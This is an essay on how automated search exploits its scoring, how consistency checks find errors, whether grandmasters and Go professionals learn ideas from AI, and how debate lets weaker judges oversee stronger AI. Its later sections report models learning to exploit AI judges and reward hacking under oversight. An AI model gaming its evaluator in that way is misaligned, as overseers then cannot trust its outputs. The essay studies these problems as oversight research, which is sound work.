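Automatic searches often score well in ways their designers didn't want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve ways of moving about. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over.

The detector search produced a more recent example. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies within its range. When they used fewer, the program found designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the scored frequencies. Suppose the range runs from 800 to 3,000 Hz, the team scores ten frequencies, and each resonance is 1 Hz wide. The design then gets an excellent score even though it is very sensitive in less than 0.5% of the range.

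Thompson also had to prevent an exploit. A wire that carries the input straight to the output can't tell the two tones apart, but his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to them, so such a circuit would have earned a small positive score. The search would have become stuck on these circuits, so he corrected the scoring formula to give them zero.

A solution can work by unintended means without being an exploit. Thompson never intended unconnected cells to affect each other, but the finished circuit did distinguish the tones. People can check whether a high score reflects the ability they wanted by measuring that ability in another way. The resonant detector would score poorly at frequencies between the original ones, while a sensitive detector would keep most of its score. Similarly, Sims could have required his creatures to travel much farther than their own height.

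Whether a winning solution counts as a good one sometimes depends on what people want. The cyclic attack is legal and is a discovery for someone who wants to beat KataGo, but it is closer to an exploit for someone who wants to learn good Go, because it relies on the opponent failing to defend a group that a competent player would save. The result of the game can't settle which description is right, so somebody has to decide what the test is for, preferably before the search begins.

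### Finding errors without knowing the answer

All these checks need a way to tell whether a solution has succeeded. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a method for cases where nobody knows the right answer. A judge asks the model several questions whose answers must fit together in a known way. If the answers don't fit together, at least one is wrong.

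Researchers have found that a chess engine can give opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. Once neither side can castle, reflecting a position from left to right doesn't change White's chances, because every legal move has a mirror image. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning on one board and 40% on its reflection (invented numbers). The estimates are 30 percentage points apart, so even without knowing the true figure, we can tell that at least one of them is off by 15 points or more.

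Checking a model's answers for inconsistencies also works outside games. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time. They also found that a model making bail decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal record.

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. An engine would pass the mirror test if it rated every position as even, which would make it useless, or if it misjudged a cyclic group in the same way on the original and mirrored boards. Consistency checks can show that a model is unreliable in some kind of position and give a minimum size for the error, but they can't show that a surprising answer is right.

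### Designing a fair test

A solution that came out of a long search needs a fresh test, because the search may have selected it for passing by luck. Suppose a program tests 10,000 useless designs, and noise gives each a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing. About ten will pass. If an engineer retests those ten under new random conditions, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them will pass again. Thompson saw this on a small scale when the best circuit in his first random population scored slightly above zero because of noise, although it put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone.

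Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is wrong, so the second measurement should share as little as possible with the first. The antenna's chamber test met this condition. For a detector design, a laboratory model would be better than another run of the simulator, and a simulator written by a different team would be somewhere in between. In backgammon, an analyst can repeat a rollout with a program that was trained differently. If the two results differ, at least one of the programs may play that position badly.

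Somebody should also try to make the solution fail. Ordinary use mostly covers common situations, so it can miss a rare weakness for years, as it did with KataGo, while an attacker searches for weaknesses directly. A failed attack is better evidence for the solution if the attackers tried hard and had a lot of access. Attackers need to try again after engineers repair a weakness, since the 2024 attack on KataGo was a variation on one that its developer had already trained it to resist.

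Finally, the test conditions should vary at least as much as they will in use. Thompson proposed evolving his next circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them. He admitted that success wasn't certain, because nobody can test every combination.

An engineer must choose which combinations to try, and even a partial explanation helps with that choice. Any engineer would check a circuit at different temperatures, but varying the supply voltage becomes especially important once the engineer knows that the circuit depends on cells with no connection to the output, which may be acting through the power-supply wiring.

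## Can people learn the ideas a machine has found?

Backgammon players copied TD-Gammon's opening moves and did well with them, but a player can copy a move without knowing what makes it good. Finding out whether people have learned the idea behind a move requires testing them in positions where they have no machine move to copy. An early example comes from chess in the late 1970s.

### Walter Browne and the perfect defence

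Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories who helped to create Unix, built a database of every chess position with king and queen against king and rook. A program can fill such a database by working backwards. It first marks the positions in which the side with the queen can give checkmate or win the rook at once. It then marks those in which every reply by the defender leads to a marked position, then those from which the attacker can reach one of these, and so on. The completed database shows how far each position is from a win, and therefore which move is best. *NOTES ON QUEEN AND KING vs. ROOK AND KING* (1980), from the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, gives the size of such a database as about two million entries. Four pieces on 64 squares have 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, arrangements, and the board's symmetry reduces that about eightfold.

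Strong players thought this ending was an easy win for the queen. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes inviting several of them to prove it against the database at a tournament in New Jersey, where they repeatedly failed. The best-known player to fail was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, who played two games against Thompson's chess machine Belle. A game is a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. According to DavidMMIX's notes in *Browne v Belle*, the first game ended after 45 moves, when Browne conceded that he would run out of time. He prepared for a rematch and won it. According to *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, he took the rook on move 50.

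Browne can't have memorised two million positions, so he must have learned something shorter. DavidMMIX points to the last 16 moves of the win, in which Browne repeatedly created zugzwang, where the defender would be safe if they could pass, but any move makes things worse. A player can remember that technique and use it in positions they have never seen.

The British AI researcher Donald Michie used the term "human window" for machine knowledge in a form that people can run in their heads. A complete table falls outside the window because it is far too big to remember, though using it takes almost no calculation. So does a bare search program, which is short enough to write on a page but has too many steps for anyone to carry out. People can use knowledge between these extremes, made up of a modest number of patterns and rules that each take a little thought to apply.

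Thompson's table contains answers but no patterns or rules, so Browne had to work those out for himself. A neural network may be a better source of them. It has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are chess positions, so it can't store a separate answer for each position and must rely on features that many positions share. Some of those features might be ideas that people don't have.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

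In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero had found and teach them to chess grandmasters. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, but they started from a list of concepts that people could name, while Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's own choices.

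When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, with 16,384 entries in each of the two layers the team studied. A concept vector is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position.

To find a vector, the team ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it had rated lower or explored less. They assumed that some concept made the chosen line better, so the concept's score should be at least as high in that line as in the rejected one after every move. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

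Suppose, to take a tiny invented example, that a layer has only three numbers.

| Position | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, move 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rejected line, move 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chosen line, move 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rejected line, move 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose also that the score has to be at least 1 higher in the chosen line, because otherwise a vector of zeros would work. The smallest weights that work are 1, 0 and 0. They give scores of 2 against 1 after the first move and 3 against 1 after the second. The concept is whatever the first number responds to, which nobody knows yet.

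Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, so the team also looked for vectors that scored lower in the chosen line. They added rejected lines that branched off later in the plan to reduce the number of vectors that fit by accident. With thousands of weights and relatively few comparisons, many such vectors would have remained, along with many that represented ideas chess players already had.

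### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

To favour advanced ideas, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then tested whether each concept could help another network. They collected further positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that was weak on the concept, agreeing with the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others.

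Students that studied a concept's examples improved more than students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably general skill rather than the particular concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To judge whether a concept was new to people, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games through its network, then the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they counted how many independent directions the network's activity covered. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The team then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set's directions, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. Of the concepts that had passed the first test, 27.1% failed this one. Out of every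 10,000 candidates, about 240 passed the first test and 175 passed both.

Like Maia's predictions of human chess moves, the second test is based on the moves people play, so it misses ideas they had but didn't use. It also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent human games, and that representation may not include everything people see in them. Passing the test is reasonable evidence that a concept is unusual in human play, but it can't show that no human ever had it.

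### Teaching four grandmasters

The team recruited four leading grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. In the first stage, they tried to find the best continuation. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but with no explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The team had divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random.

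| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four did better, and together they went from 25% to 47%. (The paper prints the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but the scores give 9.)

In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then moved the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time matters a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White loses material by the usual count of piece values but still stands better, because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have a lost position. Provoking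 a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, though queen sacrifices for long-term advantage are rare. AlphaZero's way of combining them is new. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues report that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The changes add up to 11 extra puzzles, and with that pattern of rises and falls the standard error must be at least 0.32. Even so, luck alone would seldom produce a gain this large.

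The cause of the gain is less clear. The team describes no comparison group of players who studied something else between the tests. The test on student networks included such a comparison, using random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the same design would have worked with people. Without a comparison group, the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the puzzles or learned that the answer was usually a quiet, strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think it less likely for players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. That's a fair point, although a player who has just scored 0 out of 12 has a strong reason to change how they search.

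The team presents the study as a proof of concept. It shows that top players can learn something from examples chosen by looking inside a network, but it does not show whether they learned the concepts themselves.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Professional Go has provided a much larger, unplanned experiment. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals everywhere began to study with machines, and most of their official games are on record. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

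To measure the quality of a professional's move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

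Quality had been almost flat for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–17. Novelty also rose sharply, though it should have kept falling. Each new game adds to the stock of known sequences, so the next game departs from that stock later.

New moves also became better. The next table shows average move quality, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with familiar moves before AI. The figures come from the study's regression, which accounts for differences between players and stages of the game.

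| | Familiar moves | New moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AI, professionals' new moves were usually worse than familiar ones. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, though new moves were still very slightly worse on average. The figures don't show that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. Studying with AI may have increased both novelty and the quality of play.

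As with move 37, KataGo is not a fully independent measure of quality. Many of these professionals trained with it or with similar programs, so a player who picked up a mistaken preference from the programs would score higher without playing better. This probably explains little of the rise, but it is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

### Did the players copy or understand?

The simplest explanation of the improvement is that professionals memorised the machine's moves. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, suggest that people may have copied AI solutions and kept using them. They point out that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Lee Sedol complained about this kind of copying in an MIT Technology Review article,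 which towforce (2026) quotes in *Article*, a post on a computer chess forum. Lee said he had learned Go as an art, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. About 40% of the professionals' moves were the ones KataGo would have chosen. When the team removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players can't have memorised the whole position because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. And it rose for moves made directly after an opponent had departed from the machine's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

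The team also checked whether the rise in novelty came from players repeating moves they had seen a program make at home. It generated 600,000 moves of AI play and added them to the collection as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's win. Any human move that repeated one of these sequences then no longer counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

These results rule out that players only recited whole sequences, but not that they copied smaller patterns. A player can reproduce a memorised corner pattern in a position that is new as a whole. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Still, someone who knows which corner pattern suits an unfamiliar board has learned more than a list of moves.

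An earlier study suggests that players needed to see more than the machine's moves in order to learn from it. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. On average, a professional's move was 3.5 percentage points worse than that of the program Leela Zero. This gap barely shrank after AlphaGo beat Lee, when players could see the machine's moves but had to guess the reasons. It shrank markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out as a free program that showed the moves it was considering, its estimated chance of winning after each, and how it expected play to continue.

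Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. "Reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displayed, which never included a reason that would apply to another position. The blogger Karlsson points out that direct access to the program also made a huge amount of practice possible, which could explain the improvement just as well. AlphaGo's published games give only one answer for each position, whereas a player with Leela Zero can change a stone and run the program again, as often as they like, until they see what the answer depends on.

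The date of the change is uncertain as well. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who date the turning point to the release of another free program in early 2017. They found that players improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and about two points within two years, with larger gains among younger players. If professionals were already using such a program by early 2017, any improvement in the months after AlphaGo's win may not have come from studying moves alone.

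South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and some professional Go players had no access to AI programs while they served. Players with access improved significantly once the free programs appeared, while those in the military did not. This makes it unlikely that the whole profession was improving for some unrelated reason. But soldiers probably also have less time for Go, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

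The gains came in roughly the first 50 moves that each player made, and play did not improve in the middle and later parts of the game. Positions early in a game resemble each other, so a lesson from one often applies to another. By the middle of a game, positions differ so much that a player may not recognise where a lesson applies. This suggests professionals learned many useful patterns and judgements about openings, but did not acquire the machine's general ability to evaluate a board.

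The top player, Shin Jinseo, studies with KataGo every morning and told Fanatical Futurist (2026), "I constantly think about why AI chose a move". The article that towforce quotes says that even he doesn't understand all of the AI's moves. Live in the Future quotes him as saying, after his 2026 series against KataGo, that copying AI moves had brought him "frequent, easy losses" and that he had learned to build positions in his own style. If the quotation is accurate, it illustrates why copying can fail, since an AI move may be best only for someone who can handle the complicated fight that follows.

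### Giving people words for machine concepts

Neither the grandmasters nor the Go professionals received an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues doubted they could write one. They describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. For the concept with the bishop detour, they admit it isn't clear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero.

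Schut and colleagues tried to place each concept by measuring how it related to known ones. The bishop concept was connected with gaining space and with recapturing material. These connections help a player know roughly where to look, but not when the idea applies. Any description in ordinary language will also make a new concept sound like the old ones, because the words already have meanings. Schut and colleagues therefore suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

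New terms of this kind are common in chess. Rubery mentions that the grandmaster John Nunn calls one way of resisting the queen a "third-rank defence". A player who knows the phrase can recognise a family of positions and look up or discuss how to beat the defence. The name is useful because people agree on which positions it covers.

In 2025 Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should create new words shared with machines. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so researchers can add an invented word and adjust its numbers until the model responds to it in a chosen way. They made one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made its answers more varied.

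People already had the ideas of length and variety, so this demonstration taught a human concept to a machine. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder. If researchers attached a new word to one of AlphaZero's concepts, they would still have to show that people could use it. Chess players could study some positions that fit the word and some that don't, and then sort new ones. If several players sorted them correctly, the word would have a meaning they shared with the machine, rather than being only a name for something they didn't understand.

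Some networks, and some parts of the same network, may be easier to describe than others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may also have dropped information that the network no longer needed once it was close to choosing a move, in which case they would contain less to translate than "alien" suggests.

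Chess and Go are well suited to this research because a strong engine can evaluate any position within seconds. Schut and colleagues note that the value of a new concept is harder to establish in science or medicine. If researchers extracted an unfamiliar concept from a network that predicts disease, doctors might learn to recognise it in scans and agree with the network more often. Researchers would still need data from new patients to find out whether the concept predicts the disease.

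### What follows when people learn an idea, or fail to

If people learn an idea well enough to apply it to new cases, then people can understand it, even if no human would have thought of it. Teaching people the idea also allows further checks, because someone who understands it can look for cases where it should fail.

Successful teaching doesn't show that the idea is good. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. If Go players learned to judge looped groups of stones the way KataGo did before its developer knew about the cyclic attack, they would agree with KataGo more often but be easier to beat. A fair test needs a measure independent of the teacher. Browne's second game had one, because the rules of chess decided whether he had won.

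The successes also don't show how much of a machine's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters studied 13 concepts that the team had selected because another network could learn them, and improved on eight. They might have done much worse on concepts that hadn't been selected this way.

Failure to learn is even harder to interpret. The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 concepts, but each result is based on only four puzzles before and four after. Even if they had learned every concept, with their chance of solving a puzzle rising from 25% to 47% each time, they would still have shown no gain on about five of the 13 by chance. These scores are therefore not evidence that those five were harder to learn than the others.

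Even when people clearly fail to learn a machine's idea, the cause may be the teaching. The grandmasters had limited time, saw only examples, and couldn't try their own moves to see how AlphaZero would answer. Schut and colleagues suggest adding that option, and the Go results give reason to expect it would help. The form in which an idea first appears also matters, because it can be much longer than necessary. Anthropic's team cut the Riemann proof to a small fraction of its original length within days. A first failure also doesn't show that no human can succeed, since Browne failed to beat Belle's perfect defence within 50 moves in their first game but managed it in the rematch.

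## How can a weaker judge assess reasoning that no test settles?

Chess players can test a machine's idea by playing it and seeing who wins. People have no such test for an AI system's argument about how much animal welfare matters, or about which policies would keep the peace between great powers for a century. The moral question may never get an answer everyone can confirm, and the answer to the strategic one will come too late to help. The person judging the argument has no proof to check and often knows less about the subject than the AI system does.

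Novices face the same problem when human experts disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He thinks novices can sometimes have good reasons for relying on an expert, whereas Hardwig had called such reliance blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence novices can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

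### Judging an AI adviser by Goldman's criteria

A novice can't tell whether most of the premises in an expert's argument are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. But the novice can still watch two experts debate. If Ann answers each of Ben's points and Ben never manages to answer hers, that is some evidence that Ann knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers may be a sign of expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without being experts.

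A novice judge can learn almost nothing about the quality of a language model's reasoning from its speed and polish. The model can also produce what looks like a rebuttal to any objection, and the judge may lack the expertise to tell whether it works. The judge can learn more from the parts a novice can check. Anyone can look up a quotation or a date, and a careful reader can often tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Errors there count against the model, but getting those parts right gives little reason to accept a disputed moral premise.

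Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners give them to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on exams and benchmarks. Most of their questions have known answers, so a high score is better evidence about an adviser's legal knowledge than about its judgement on what the law should be.

Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A similar bias can arise in an AI adviser even if it doesn't want anything, because its developer profits when users like its answers, and training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Goldman says a bias is hardest for a novice to detect when it affects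 a whole field. Most leading language models have had some training on human approval, so asking a rival company's model may not remove this bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess that claim today, but on the day itself anyone there can see whether it is true. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude that this person has expertise without learning any astronomy.

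Judging an AI system by its track record works for forecasts of next year's inflation. It works poorly for century-long strategies, because nobody can wait for even one result, and it may not work at all in ethics, where the answer may never become obvious to everyone. A judge could instead rely on the system's record in mathematics or short-term forecasting. That would be good evidence that the system reasons carefully from its premises, but much weaker evidence that it chooses good moral premises.

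### Do ten AI systems count as ten witnesses?

A second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if that adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. So when nine advisers out of ten agree, the nine may provide no more evidence than one of them would. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him.

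The effect is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question on which the judge starts with no view. As an invented example, suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time and both say yes.

| Relation between the advisers | Chance of agreement if the first is right | Chance of agreement if the first is wrong | Odds that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 |
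| Some shared errors | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 |
| Exact copies | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 |

One adviser alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so a copy adds nothing.

Asking one language model the same question ten times is close to the last case. Its answers vary a little, so repetition can remove random slips, but it can't remove a mistake the model learned in training. Models from different companies are probably somewhere in the middle, because their developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output. A judge can estimate how dependent two models are by giving them questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. The result may not carry over to ethics, where the models could share mistakes found in most of their training text.

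An adviser can be useful without reaching a conclusion independently. Goldman notes that someone adds some evidence if they hear another expert's reasons, look for objections the expert hadn't considered and still agree. An AI system can check another system's argument in this way. If it finds a real flaw that the judge can also see, it no longer matters whether the two systems are independent.

### How debate narrows a dispute

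*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to find such flaws. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

The motive for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If someone else supplies a certificate, a short proof that is easy to check, the judge can also settle problems in the class NP. An opponent who may object to the certificate extends the range further, as does each additional round of replies. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, and both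 sides play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

In one of their examples, the question is how many primes there are below 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice, one of two debaters, says 173, and the judge doesn't have time to test a thousand numbers. The judge asks Alice for separate counts of the two halves. She says there are 97 primes below 512, which is correct, and 76 from 512 to 1,023, which is one too many. The judge only has to confirm that her figures add up to 173. Bob, the other debater, says her count for the upper half is wrong, so Alice must divide that half in the same way.

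| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |

Alice's figures have to add up, so at least one half always contains a false count, and Bob can follow it. After ten divisions, they are arguing about a single number. Alice says that 1,001 is prime. Bob says it isn't, and the judge finds that it equals 7 × 143. Bob wins, although the judge never counted the primes. If Alice had said 172 and counted honestly, Bob would have lost whichever halves he disputed. For primes below a billion billion, 60 divisions would be enough, though both debaters would have to be able to count them.

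A debate about an everyday question can take a similar form, as in another of Irving and colleagues' examples, where Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can look up. Each debater is supposed to choose the objection that matters most, so they don't list every advantage of each place. But the judge still has to be able to say which place sounds better once the facts are clear, and moral disputes often depend on such comparisons.

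In a first experiment on debate, the judge was a small neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only about 74% of the time. Neither program could fake a pixel, whereas people arguing about ethics have few facts that both sides must accept. Irving and colleagues say that someone could reasonably trust debate to distinguish cats from dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions.

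### Early experiments with language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the two debaters each argued for a different one over three rounds. Software showed the judge which quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

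| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who had read the stories would probably have scored at least 89%, so debate gave human judges nearly all the benefit of reading them. Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval, and judges became more accurate. Doing the same for a single adviser made judges less accurate, because it helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. This is a good reason for a judge to prefer two opposed advisers to one very capable adviser.

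However, these judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't seen the story, and an authentic quotation could remedy that. Someone judging an unfamiliar moral argument may have all the relevant text and still be unable to judge it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and weaker language models replaced human judges.

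Debate beat the single adviser on every task. It clearly improved on a judge answering without help only where the judge lacked the text. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues warn that beating the single adviser is a weak test, because they made that adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser could choose its side, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose correctly or not. In debate, a wrong choice convinced them less often.

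### Later experiments with human and AI judges

Human judges also bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When people had the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it.

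Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. On the measure that Rahman and colleagues used, where lower is better, judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after hearing one adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. The experiment did not hide a text from the judges, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

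This result extends the case for debate from judges who lack access to a particular text to judges who lack knowledge. But 57.6% isn't much better than guessing between two answers. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 afterwards, and guessing would produce 53 or more about one time in 12. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it may have done little more than stop people favouring the wrong answer.

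Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no arrangement significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, even larger ones. When similar judges discussed their answers, correct minorities switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect minorities did, while the reverse was true in diverse panels. This is what we would expect if similar judges share mistakes, and it is a practical reason to diversify a panel before enlarging it.

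*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that debate helps a weaker AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. In experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate clearly helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and both conditions held in those three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

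Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say that nobody knows whether it holds for subjects where a program can't check the answer. Both conditions would be hard to meet in ethics, because an experimenter needs known answers to find out whether a critic is better than the judge, and the judge needs objections that can be checked. In programming, the critic can name an input on which the code fails, and the judge can try it, but the judge has no similar way to test a critic's claim that an argument undervalues liberty.

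People seem to judge better when they rely on concrete evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes judges who had to solve mysteries and could explain their decisions. Those who cited physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the stories also varied in difficulty. In one story, many judges inferred from a colonel's large pockets that he had hidden a necklace, and they overlooked the heel marks.

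Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, whereas the original proposal was about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a benefit from such training, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts at about 4%. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training also makes models less likely to exploit an AI judge. But they mention another experiment in which debaters got better at mathematics and still learned to exploit the judge.

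### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob could point to the wrong half because he could count both halves himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano concluded from experiments with human debaters that an honest debater often can't locate the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem: Bob may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

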